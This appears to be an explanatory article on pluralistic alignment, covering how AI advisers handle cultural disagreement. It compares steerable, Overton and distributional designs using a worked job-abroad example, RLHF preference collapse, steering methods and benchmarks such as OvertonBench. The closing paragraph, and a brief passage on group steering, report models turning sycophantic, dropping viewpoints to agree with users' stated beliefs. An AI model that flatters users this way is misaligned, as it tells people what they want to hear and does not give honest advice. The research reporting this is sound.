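# Steerable, Overton and distributional pluralism in AI advice to culturally diverse users

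## Three ways an AI adviser can handle disagreement between cultures

Pluralistic alignment is a field of AI research about how an AI system should behave when its users disagree. Alignment means getting a system to act in line with human intentions and values. Since people's values differ, somebody has to decide which ones the system follows. The problem is especially serious for large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because one model answers people in Lagos, Osaka and Berlin, and many of them ask it what to do about a job, a marriage or an aging parent.

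Researchers mostly distinguish three designs. Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as one defined by a value, tradition or group. Under Overton pluralism, it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. All three differ from standard training, which tends to produce one answer for everybody.

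In a hypothetical case, a user writes, "My parents want me to turn down a job abroad and stay near them. Should I?" The possible answers are to take the job (A), stay (B) or negotiate a delay (C). In population P, 50% of people would answer A, 30% B and 20% C. In population Q, 20% would answer A, 60% B and 20% C. Both populations and all the percentages are invented.

### Why advice differs from a factual answer

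If the user had asked which documents a work visa requires, culture would not affect the answer. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), the paper that defined the three designs, distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer is one that evidence can conclusively verify or that the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer is one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or that a significant share of people agree with. The job question has only reasonable answers. Facts such as what the job pays and how frail the parents are still help, but two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what a grown child owes their parents.

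The user also has to act. An encyclopedia article on filial duty can just report the debate, but the employer wants a yes or a no. In *Thinking Together*, the philosopher Habgood-Coote (2024) starts from this need to act and describes advising as thinking through a problem together as if both people shared it, while the problem and the responsibility for deciding remain the advisee's. The relevant reasons are also the advisee's, so the adviser starts from that person's goals and commitments.

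An order gives someone a new reason to act, as when a parent sets a 10:30 curfew, while advice points to reasons that already hold. A parent who advises a teenager against a third beer should therefore withdraw the advice if the teenager wins the argument. In the job question, "stay, because your parents' wishes come first" is advice to a user who accepts that principle or might come to accept it, but closer to an instruction for anyone else.

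Habgood-Coote allows the adviser to try to change the advisee's beliefs and even preferences, as long as the conversation starts from the advisee's view. The account is therefore not an argument for steerable pluralism. It also covers advisers who recommend nothing. In one case, Fred is thinking of leaving his hometown while his partner stays, and his friend Alex advises him only by asking questions about the relationship and how the two might manage at a distance. A good adviser sometimes gives no answer, as Alex does here, and the three designs fit this kind of help awkwardly because they are defined by which answers a model gives.

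### Where the single default answer comes from

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which predicts those choices by giving each response a single score, and trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The single score loses the disagreement among raters. If six raters in ten prefer "take the job," that response scores higher, and training pushes the model toward it instead of toward a 60/40 split between the two answers.

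Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out how far the push goes. Suppose a share p of raters prefers response y to its rival. The model that best satisfies the RLHF objective then produces y with probability

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β),

where π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of giving y and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the formula raises the raters' shares to somewhere between the tenth and the hundredth power. At β = 0.1, and with a starting model that favors neither response, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% for the majority's choice.

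The same arithmetic applies to the job question. Suppose 90% of raters come from P and 10% from Q, so the pool's answers divide 47/33/20. Assume also that raters comparing any two answers split in proportion to those shares, and that the starting model is equally likely to give each answer. With β = 0.1, the trained model recommends taking the job about 97% of the time, even to users from Q, where only a fifth of people would give that answer. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding that users from Q should hear P's view.

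That is the optimum of an idealized objective. Real training mixes many goals and stops short of the optimum, but experiments still find the effect. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of three language models to favor one end of a cultural-value scale, such as individualism or collectivism. They used everyday dilemmas with two options, one for each end of the scale. On dilemmas held back from training, the models came to choose the favored side almost every time, which the researchers call default collapse.

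As training went on, the models also became less able to answer from the opposite side when explicitly instructed to, which was less predictable. This was mostly because they could no longer tell which option matched the requested view. Extra training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default largely in place. A model can therefore have a strong default and still follow instructions to answer from another view, which is important for steerable pluralism. Dierking and colleagues made their training one-sided on purpose and say that the setup does not characterize deployed models. Audits provide evidence on those. For example, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that three commercial assistants leaned individualist on family and work dilemmas, including one very close to the job question.

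Some of this narrowing is useful. In the feedback data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that is probably noise from inattention or arbitrary choices between nearly identical replies. In those cases, giving the majority extra weight corrects errors. But the reward model receives careless choices and moral disagreements in the same form.

Choosing a single answer can also discard others that most people would have accepted. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports feedback from 20 participants in Malaysia on 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts a majority found more than one response acceptable. The sample is small and comes from one country, so the percentage should not be given much weight. The distinction between preferring an answer and finding it acceptable still matters, because a definition of reasonable answers can be based on either.

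*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes technical remedies for preference collapse, its term for the concentration on a few favored outputs. Some methods limit how strongly training optimizes for the single score, and others fit separate reward models to separate segments of the population. A developer who adopts either still has to specify what the model should do with the disagreement it now preserves.

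### The three definitions

Sorensen and colleagues define steerable, Overton and distributional pluralism in terms that later work has largely kept. In their definitions, x is the user's question, y is a response and M is the model.

Let W(x) be the set of all reasonable answers to a query x. This set is called the Overton window, after the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning that it gives every answer in the window, either as a set of responses or as one response that synthesizes them. It can fail by leaving out a reasonable answer or including an unreasonable one. Overton pluralism was proposed chiefly for advice-giving. Language models of the time gave confident but inconsistent advice, and experiments had shown that the advice shifted people's judgments. A reply that sets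 out several views should encourage the user to deliberate.

Steerable pluralism adds a second input, an attribute a from a set A of perspectives that a model can be told to answer from. The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for each a in A, the response M(x, a) is consistent with a or follows from it. The main application is customization, as in writing assistants, brainstorming tools, or a chatbot that keeps to therapeutic values. Some attributes make the test stricter than others. A strict ethical theory may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, but a population usually allows several, since its members disagree. For example, "Answer as someone from Q would" has no single faithful reply when Q splits 20/60/20. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the steered answer may then need something like an Overton window within it.

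A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a reference population if it is as likely to give any particular response to a question as that population is. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that if 70% of the population holds an opinion, the model voices that opinion 70% of the time. This can be judged only over many replies. Distributional pluralism was intended for research in which the model stands in for a group of people, such as simulating populations or piloting survey questions. Advising one person is very different, so using distributional pluralism for advice needs a separate justification.

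The table shows what a user from Q would receive under each design, with the single default answer for comparison.

| Design | What the developer has to fix | Reply to a user from Q |
|---|---|---|
| Single default answer | The pool of raters (here nine-tenths from P) | "Take the job," about 97% of the time |
| Steerable | The steering attribute (here Q's majority view) | "Stay," with the reasons that people in Q's majority would give |
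| Overton | The threshold for a reasonable answer (here 10% support) | All three answers, with the case for each |
| Distributional | The reference population (here Q) | One answer, drawn by chance: "stay" 60%, "take the job" 20%, "negotiate a delay" 20% |

Sorensen and colleagues expect each design to suit different settings and do not rank them. They warn that one model may be unable to satisfy all three at once, and give Overton and distributional pluralism as an example of a likely conflict. In the job question, a model cannot lay out A, B and C for every user and also recommend only B to six users in ten.

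### Whose judgments define success

The middle column of the table lists choices that the definitions leave open. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that the literature has often failed to separate what a model should do with disagreement from whose judgments determine whether it has succeeded. They treat the three designs as answers to the first question. The people whose judgments count are chosen separately, and may be an aggregate population, a country or region, or a subgroup within one.

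The choice of reference population changes the advice. A distributional adviser says "stay" 30% of the time with P as its reference population, 60% with Q, and 45% with an equal mixture of the two. An Overton adviser's window may shrink or grow depending on whose support counts and where the developer sets the threshold. Steering an adviser to an attribute such as "Q's view of family duty" also requires asking people in Q what that view is, and parents and their adult children may well report different ones.

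A model can match a broad reference population overall while failing groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with two invented groups, and P and Q can illustrate it too. A pool made up equally of P and Q divides 35/45/20. If a model gives users from P the answers of Q and vice versa, its replies overall still divide 35/45/20, matching the pool exactly, but it says "stay" to users from Q half as often as people in Q would.

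Only 29 of the 70 works state both an objective and an empirical reference population clearly enough for Wu and Bodhwani to classify them. None of the 29 tests Overton pluralism against the views of a particular country or subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani used strict search rules, so other relevant work may exist. Still, a developer who claims that an assistant covers the range of reasonable views within a given culture would find little support in this literature.

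The two surveys disagree about whether personalization, fitting a model to one individual, is a form of steerable pluralism. Ziems and colleagues say it is, since the model steers toward that user's values. Wu and Bodhwani keep it separate because predicting one person's preferences well does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Suppose the assistant has learned from earlier conversations that the user from Q puts career first, and so recommends the job. That may be the right answer for the user, who can confirm it, but it would be a poor report of what people in Q think, which only a survey of Q could establish. A steering attribute can come from evidence about the user or from a survey, and an assistant that has only a culture label is relying on the survey.

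*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects more generally that all three designs leave out too much of how people organize, contest and act on values in society. Drawing on the sociologists George Herbert Mead and Pierre Bourdieu, the paper proposes that designers model the expectations attached to social roles, and the power and institutions that shape which views count. The objection has some force here because the figure of 60% for "stay" in Q is a head count. It does not distinguish an eldest child from a youngest, or show how many of the 60% are parents who hope to keep their own children nearby.

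## The case for adapting advice to each user's framework

Suppose the user from Q thinks that a grown child owes aging parents daily company, however much a job abroad pays. Telling this user "Take the job, your parents will adjust" is little use, because it rejects a duty the user already accepts and skips what the user still has to work out, such as whether a brother could take over for two years, or how to turn the employer down without ruling out future work there. An adviser who takes the duty as given can help with those questions.

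The core of the case for steerable pluralism is that people act on reasons they accept, so advice built on reasons they reject mostly goes unused, however good it would be for someone else. Habgood-Coote's account of advising partly supports this, but it also allows the adviser to question the advisee's commitments.

A second argument is that advice should serve all users equally. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model fails populations who don't share its outlook if it is aligned so heavily to that outlook that nobody can steer it elsewhere. They cite studies in which many language models leaned American, liberal and wealthy. Users who share the default never notice the problem. In the job example, half the people in P would take the job anyway, and they get advice that fits their framework without asking for it. Since the default already suits some users, steering gives others the same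 fit. This argument is probably harder to answer than the first, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what advice is.

Building models for local languages does not solve the problem. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which regional models learned the local language but still reflected American values.

Some cultural adaptation is uncontroversial because it only involves getting the facts right. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Pluralism Evaluation Framework*, a draft scheme for testing how models handle local context, describes a rural teacher who asks how to make a classroom accessible to a student with mobility problems. The weaker of two sample replies tells the teacher to comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act, although the teacher never mentioned a country. That advice gets the law wrong if the teacher is outside the United States.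 The dispute over steering concerns cases like the job question, which the facts don't settle.

### Changing the recommendation or only the wording

An adviser can adapt the framing of its advice (tone, idiom and reasons) or its substantive position (what it recommends). For example, it could advise every user to take a job abroad, but talk to one about career growth and to another about the money they could send home. Or it could advise the second user to stay in their home country.

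Evidence from human advisers supports tailoring the framing of advice to culture less than one might expect. *When Should Advice Be Given?* asked 572 people in the United States and 540 in mainland China to read a scenario in which a friend advised them. Both groups judged the advice better, and were more likely to follow it, when the friend first offered emotional support and talked through the problem. *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures* reports two studies of students. In one, 319 Chinese and 262 American students recalled advice they had received, and features of its style, source and content mattered to different degrees in the two groups. In the other, 227 Chinese and 248 American students read a scenario, and advice worked better in both groups if the friend explained why the action would help and why it was feasible.

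These studies cover two countries and advice from friends, so they can't show how an AI should talk to people in Lagos. They suggest that a developer could use much the same sequence for Chinese and American users: sympathy, then analysis, then a recommendation with reasons. The case for steering therefore has to rest mainly on adapting the substance of the advice. Adapting only the framing also creates a problem, because the model gives everyone the same default recommendation in whatever style each person finds most persuasive.

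A model can adapt the substance of its advice to a stated value rather than to a culture. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) has a model choose between answers to everyday questions on this basis. In one worked example, a user wonders how to force a husband to make friends and whether to threaten a breakup. The model is instructed to choose the response that strongly demonstrates care, and the selected answer is a serious conversation rather than the ultimatum. Given a different value, the model might choose a different answer.

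### How developers steer a model

The simplest method is to add a line to the prompt. That line can describe the user ("The user is from India") without specifying how the answer should change, or it can specify the perspective to take ("answer as most people in India would"), and the two are easy to confuse.

Naming a group in the prompt may not change a model's answers much. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) steered four fairly small models toward 13 American demographic groups. On survey questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the unsteered models picked a given group's top answer 29.1% of the time. A one-line persona naming the group raised this to 30.2%. Training on thousands of response pairs built from the group's survey answers raised it to 40.6%, though it also changed how sycophantic the models were. Zhao and colleagues treat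 the persona result as a lower bound on the effect of naming a group, and the effect may well be greater in larger models.

According to *PICACO*, models also struggle to reconcile conflicting values in a prompt, such as stimulation and tradition. This matters for the job question because someone who cared only about family duty, or only about independence, would probably not be asking it.

A written value profile gives the model more to work with. For the user from Q it might read, "Puts obligations to parents ahead of income, but thinks adult children should choose where they live." The person can write one, or a model can infer it. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, did the second in two steps. One language model, the encoder, read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a description of the values behind them. Another, the decoder,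 read only that description and a new item, and predicted how the person would rate it. The researchers then measured how much the profile helped:

information in the profile = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, profile),

where Y is the person's rating, X is the item, and H is the decoder's average prediction loss on ratings it has not seen. If knowing the profile doesn't improve the predictions, the difference is zero.

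On four large datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings they summarized. They also predicted people's ratings better than demographic details did on four of the five datasets that included such details. The exception was an American opinion survey, where party affiliation was highly predictive. The tasks included judging whether a text was toxic or hateful, which is quite different from giving career advice. For advice, a bigger advantage may be that a user can read and correct a profile.

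Developers can also write profiles for groups. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) used 5% of a survey's data to build profiles for 22 demographic groups. On most value dimensions, a model steered with a group's profile predicted that group's most common answers better than a model given only the group's name.

A third method shows the model examples of a group's judgments. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Spica*, began with a bank of scenarios, each with a user's question, several kinds of response, and ratings of those responses by individual members of each group. When a new question arrives, the system ranks the stored scenarios by three things:

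- similarity to the new question
- stability, which is high when members of the group give the same response similar ratings
- contrast, which is high when each member rates some responses much higher than others

It then puts the top scenarios into the prompt. With the stronger model, the most effective format showed both a well-rated and a badly rated response for each scenario. For a user from Q, a past question about taking in a sick mother would outrank an equally similar one if people in Q agree and feel strongly about the first but are divided or indifferent about the second. A likely drawback is that a ranking that rewards agreement tends to make a group look more united than it is.

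Chen and colleagues tested this on four American groups, defined by party and religious participation. When the system retrieved examples by similarity alone, both Democratic groups preferred GPT-4o's steered answers to its unsteered ones, but both Republican groups preferred the unsteered answers, even though the examples came from their own members' ratings. With the full ranking, all four groups preferred the steered answers. The gains were only 0.05 to 0.10 points on a five-point scale, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant. A smaller model showed almost no gain.

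A model can also generate the examples. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, had a model fill in a group's answers itself, searching for the set in which each answer best predicted the others. These worked about as well as real survey answers when used as examples. On questions about national opinion, accuracy was 71.7% with the model's answers and 71.2% with the real ones, and both beat a bare persona prompt. Turkey and Jordan benefited a lot, but Nigeria and Russia showed no significant gain, and results for Brazil got worse. Populations that are scarce in the training data, which the equal-service argument is about, tended to benefit least. For these populations, a limited number of human answers helped more when the researchers collected them on the questions where the model was least certain.

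The most resource-intensive methods train a model on the group's preferences. A group-specific reward model scores responses as one group's raters would. Developers can use it to train an assistant or only to select among answers. *CRISP* (2026) uses it for selection: a language model drafts several answers to a cultural scenario, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. *CRISP*'s reward models were better at selecting answers than general-purpose reward models, some of them much larger.

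How developers train such a model can limit how far it departs from the default. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, built reward models for seven countries, starting from a "global" model trained on broad preference data. They dropped most comparisons in which a country's rater and the global model agreed, since these teach nothing specific to the country. They gave each remaining comparison the weight

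W = min(p / (1 − p), 1)^(1/β),

where p is the probability that the global model assigns to the rater's choice and β controls how steeply the weight falls. With β at 1, a choice that the global model gives a 45% chance gets a weight of 0.82, and a choice it gives 10% gets 0.11.

In tests with one base model, the tuned method predicted the countries' ratings correctly 63.4% of the time on average, against 58.6% for the global model and 62.1% for ordinary training on all of a country's data. On the subset where a country's raters differed from the global model, it matched the raters' choices only 28.7% of the time. A version that kept the filter but dropped the weights reached 63.0% on that subset but did much worse overall. Oh and colleagues do not want the highest possible score on the subset, because strong disagreements may include careless ratings and may go along with harmful content.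 That concern is fair, but if raters in Q choose "stay" and the global model gives "take the job" a probability near 100%, the method gives the raters' choice very little weight, even though steering is supposed to respect this kind of disagreement.

Agarwal and colleagues don't use a separate reward model. They took the survey answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries and had language models turn them into about 500,000 dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They then trained separate versions of a model for five of the countries. On a different cultural survey, these versions matched the countries' scores more closely than strong baselines did, including a "user is from" prompt, with up to 27.7% less error. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the replies more representative of their national values. By design, the evaluators chose the reply that was more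 typical of their country rather than the one they agreed with, so a model could do well in that comparison in India and still give a particular Indian user advice that the user can't accept.

### Where the steering attribute comes from

All these methods need an attribute to adapt to, and the best reason to use one is that the user stated it. Someone who writes, "I'm Catholic, and I want to handle this the way the Church teaches," has chosen the framework and can drop it in the next message. Users can also name a value instead of a group, or save their preferences in an assistant's memory. But Ziems and colleagues note that most end users have little influence over how these systems are designed. Stating an attribute also helps only users who think to do it, and those who assume the default answer is the only sensible one have no reason to ask for another.

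The operator, the organization that deploys the model in its own product, can set the attribute instead, through standing instructions that users usually don't see. A church, for example, might run a counseling app that answers according to the church's teaching. This is easy to defend when people chose the service for its outlook, but much harder for a public health assistant that answers everyone according to the majority religion, because users may not know about the setting and may have nowhere else to go.

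When users don't state the attribute, as presumably most don't, the model has to infer it from their language, name, location or earlier conversations. This inference can go wrong in simple ways. In another of the Collective Intelligence Project's examples, a user who is having Thai in-laws to dinner asks about a gift, and the only culture mentioned is the in-laws'. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may guess at culture from superficial cues in images, and the people in a picture may not be the ones whose judgments should count.

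Even a correct guess about culture leaves something open. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) compared models playing a generic member of a culture with the values of actual subgroups. The models came closer to some subgroups than to others, and which ones they favored varied between communities and sometimes between models. So "answer as someone from Q" may in practice mean one part of Q, and the developer hasn't chosen which. (Whether a culture label describes the person asking is a further problem.)

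Inferring values from what people have said and chosen looks more promising than inferring culture from cues, given that the value profiles did better than demographics. A user's past decisions about family are probably a better guide to the job question than a surname is. But inferring profiles of individuals reduces their privacy, a concern that Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues raise. Sorting users into a few broad value clusters is one way to reduce that concern.

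An assistant can also check its guess about a user's framework with the user. For example, it could ask, "Should I take it as settled that you want to live near your parents, or is that part of the question?" The user can answer in one short reply, and the question avoids culture labels.

### Who decides which perspectives are allowed

Sorensen and colleagues list among the limitations of steerable pluralism that someone has to decide which attributes a model will accept. Developers may want to exclude some attributes, such as hate speech, and the choice can be as subjective as deciding which answers are reasonable under Overton pluralism. If a company with one outlook draws up the list, that outlook can still shape the advice, even though steering was meant to reduce its influence.

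One proposal is that models should be steerable to many attributes within an acceptable range. The Collective Intelligence Project takes a similar position. It separates what a model can do from what developers and users let it do, and it requires models to protect well-being and rights in every culture. For example, a model that discusses a healing tradition should respect it but still put medical safety first.

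This reply has some force, because a limit requires less agreement than a default. People in P and Q who disagree about the job can still agree that an adviser shouldn't help parents hide their child's passport. No plausible limit would rule out taking the job, staying or negotiating a delay, so the model can freely adapt its advice on that question to each user's framework.

A harder case is a father who asks how to choose a husband for his adult daughter and wants an answer from a tradition that gives him the decision. A developer could refuse to steer toward that tradition at all, or could steer toward it and refuse only advice on pressuring the daughter. The second policy seems better because it keeps more of the benefit of steering and doesn't require the developer to judge a whole way of life. But P and Q may disagree about what counts as pressure, and whoever sets the limit then decides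 for both, so fixed limits greatly weaken the objection but don't remove it.

Some perspectives can drop out even when nobody writes a list. The weights that Oh and colleagues use mute whatever the global model most strongly rejects. Recruitment also limits the choice. Chen and colleagues picked party and religion partly because they could reliably find those groups on a crowd-work platform, and they warn readers not to take the choice as an endorsement. Oh and colleagues left out several countries with too few participants. Agarwal and colleagues trained models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe but could not find enough people there to judge the replies, so those two models did not receive the human evaluation that the Indian, Brazilian and Japanese models did.

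## The case for showing everyone the range of reasonable views

Steering works best when users say which framework they hold, and most don't. An Overton-pluralistic adviser doesn't need to know, because it gives everyone who asks about the job abroad the case for each answer, and users can take up whichever argument fits. Suppose a user lives in Q but belongs to the fifth of people there who would take the job. An adviser steered by the label "Q" would tell this user to stay. The Overton adviser would include the case for taking the job, along with the cases for the two views the user disagrees with.

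Mistakes also do less harm when the adviser shows a range of views. A steered adviser that guesses a user's values wrong gives a recommendation built on someone else's, and the user may never find out. With an Overton reply, a user who rejects one of the views only has to skip a paragraph. This is probably the best argument for the Overton design, and it gets stronger the less the adviser knows about its users.

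Showing everyone the range of reasonable views should also help people deliberate. A user considering a job far from their parents may assume that good children stay nearby, and so would never ask for the opposite case. Reading it might help them see that their choice depends on how long the job lasts. Because everyone gets the same material, a brother and sister who ask about the same parents can debate the same reasons. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) adds that explaining the reasons behind a disagreement makes the advice more transparent and leaves less room for hidden bias.

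The claim about deliberation is still mostly untested. The studies described below measure which views a reply contains, not whether readers think harder or decide better afterwards.

### How to build a window

Someone has to decide which views belong in the reply. A view can qualify through evidence or through public support. Support is easier to measure, so in practice the Overton window, the range of views to include, can come from a survey. Researchers ask people an open question, group the answers that express the same view, and drop the groups with too little support.

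In the job example, the result depends on the threshold and on whom the researchers ask. The pooled row gives P and Q equal weight.

| Reference population | Take the job (A) / stay (B) / delay (C) | Window at 25% support | Window at 15% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% / 30% / 20% | A, B | A, B, C |
| Q | 20% / 60% / 20% | B | A, B, C |
| P and Q pooled | 35% / 45% / 20% | A, B | A, B, C |

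With a 25% threshold and Q's own window, the "range of reasonable views" contains only one view, so the Overton adviser tells the user to stay, as an adviser steered to Q's majority would. Negotiating a delay is excluded from every row at this threshold, although a fifth of people in both populations would choose it. At 15%, all three answers appear in every row. Sorensen and colleagues require "a significant share" in their definition but don't specify whether that means 15% or 25%.

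How views are grouped can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose that of the 20% who favor a delay, 12% want to postpone the start by a year and 8% want a short trial period. Delay clears a 15% threshold if these count as one view, but neither clears it if they are counted separately. The survey question also matters. People often accept answers they wouldn't choose themselves, so asking "Which of these would be acceptable?" would probably widen the window for Q.

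The window can be local, built from the views of people around the user, or global. A local window fits the user's surroundings, but the adviser has to guess which population the user belongs to, which this design was supposed to avoid. A global window needs no such guess, but it favors large populations. If Q made up a tenth of the pool, an answer that 60% of Q held and nobody else did would have 6% support overall and would miss even the 15% threshold.

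A developer could instead include every answer that meets the threshold in at least one population. This protects small populations without any guess about the user, but the list gets longer with each population added. The answers also need labels. Wu and Bodhwani ask whether a model can tell users which views have broad support across groups and which have support mainly within one. For the job question, the model might say that "stay" is the majority view in Q and a minority view in P.

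Once there is a window, two measures describe how well a reply matches it. With W(x) as the window for question x and M(x) as the set of views in the model's reply, Wu and Bodhwani define them as

Coverage = |M(x) ∩ W(x)| / |W(x)|

Validity = |M(x) ∩ W(x)| / |M(x)|

At the 15% threshold, Q's window is {A, B, C}. A reply with only A and B has a coverage of 2/3 and a validity of 1. A reply with all three plus "move your parents abroad with you," which nobody in the survey suggested, has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 3/4. At the 25% threshold, the window is just {B}. A reply that lists A, B and C has full coverage at both thresholds, but its validity falls from 1 at 15% to 1/3 at 25%.

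Researchers need both measures because a model can raise its coverage by listing more views, including ones that nobody holds. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark that combines structured online debates with Reddit discussions, found that leading models overestimate the number of viewpoints.

### How much of the range models cover

An early study by Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) used yes-or-no questions and counted how many replies included both sides. This method can't show whether a model has left out a third view, such as delaying the decision. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced OvertonBench, the most careful test so far, in which people who hold a view judge whether a reply represents it.

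The researchers recruited 1,208 English speakers in the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity and balanced by political party. The 60 questions consisted of 15 political ones and 45 about everyday values from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people around the world. Some are close to the job question, such as "Should children look after parents in their old age?" Each participant took three questions. For each, they wrote a short statement of their view, rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other people.

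The votes determined the viewpoints. An algorithm grouped people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and it chose the number of groups separately for each question. On average people approved 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from outside it, so the groups are real but many of them overlap. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over the n questions:

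OvertonScore = (1/n) · Σ Coverage(M, xᵢ)

The score has no penalty for including a view that nobody holds. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people in its group. The model scores in the table are statistically adjusted for how hard each question was.

| | Every viewpoint counts equally | Viewpoints weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
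| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Lowest model (Gemma 3-27B) | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Viewpoints that at least one of the eight models covers | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Hypothetical reply with one viewpoint (the largest, if weighted) | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that models capture only a fraction of the Overton window. Their equal-weight scores probably exaggerate the problem, because the benchmark counts a viewpoint however few people hold it. On the question about gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found 13 viewpoints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reply covered two of them and so scored 0.15, but 82% of the participants held one of those two. About 60 people answered each question, so judging by the published shares, each of the other eleven "viewpoints" belonged to one person. If the benchmark had counted only viewpoints held by more than 2% of participants, the same reply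 would have scored 1.

The weighted scores don't have this weakness, but they are also low. Seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical reply that covered only the largest group's view, so models often fail to represent even the most common opinion well enough to satisfy those who hold it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier, which would make the bar of 4 harder to reach. On gun control, seven models covered none of the six viewpoints. The eighth, OpenAI's o4-mini, covered two, which 61% and 5% of participants held. That gave it 0.33 on the equal-weight measure and 0.66 on the weighted one.

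Models did better on the everyday questions, scoring between 0.37 and 0.49 with equal weights, than on the political ones, where they scored between 0.22 and 0.36. DeepSeek V3 came first on everyday questions and last on political ones, so a good overall score is a poor guide to how a model will handle a particular subject.

A reply can also sound neutral without covering many viewpoints. On the political questions, models whose replies people had judged less slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. This is weak evidence because it comes from only seven models, but a plausible explanation is that a bland middle position avoids offending most people without representing their views. For example, answering the job question with "It depends on what matters to you" would seem balanced but wouldn't present any of the reasonable views.

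Repeating the survey for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried an automated judge. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and that person's ratings of other models' replies to the same question, and had it predict how that person had rated the remaining model's reply. They tried this only on the political questions, where the predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. That was only slightly better than averaging the person's other ratings, which gave an error of 0.70.

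The main figure reported for the judge, a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, comes from runs in which the judge's predictions replaced the human ratings of one model while the other seven kept theirs. Ranking all eight models by the judge's scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for much of the gap, because people ranked it seventh and the judge ranked it first. Without it the correlation is about 0.68. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend the judge for a first screening before a human study, and it may be good enough for that. The scores it gave to three newer models (0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro) are only rough indications.

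### Training a model to cover more

Asking a model for several perspectives helps somewhat. Fu and colleagues wanted models to offer several without being asked, so they directly rewarded models for covering relevant perspectives during training. They started from a large collection of everyday situations, each with a list of relevant perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and made sure every situation had at least five perspectives.

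During training, the model answers each prompt several times in a fixed format, with a list of perspectives followed by a prose summary. Each answer earns up to 1.5 points for the share of reference perspectives it matches, up to 0.3 for perspectives that differ from one another, and up to 0.2 for following the format. Answers that score above the average for their prompt become more likely. A perspective matches a reference only if each is the other's closest counterpart, and each can match only once. Without this rule, a vague sentence about "respecting everyone's feelings" could earn credit for matching half the references.

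Without the small reward for distinctness, one model's replies kept getting longer during training, because more text meant more chances to match a reference. Adding the reward stabilized the length without reducing coverage. But neither reward discourages a distinct perspective that nobody holds, so this training increases coverage but does not train for validity.

After training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 47.2 out of 100 for how well its replies expressed the reference perspectives. When the prompt explicitly asked for several perspectives, the untrained version scored 27.3 and GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2. On a version of OvertonBench with an automated judge, the trained model scored 0.43, up from 0.34 for the prompted original, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.44. The training therefore also helped with viewpoints that came from people, but the trained model no longer beat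 GPT-5.4, probably because the first test used the same kind of machine-written perspectives as the training.

An older approach, Modular Pluralism, gives each of several communities its own small model and has a larger model merge their replies. It scored 0.39 on OvertonBench, slightly below the trained model. Wu and Bodhwani note that in such systems, no way of merging replies can recover the views of a community that has no model in the set.

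Models that cover many viewpoints when asked neutral questions may cover fewer once users reveal what they think. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split Reddit comments into single claims, grouped the claims into viewpoints, and checked how many of these viewpoints the models' replies included. Coverage fell when the prompt stated the user's belief. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users because agreement is rewarded.

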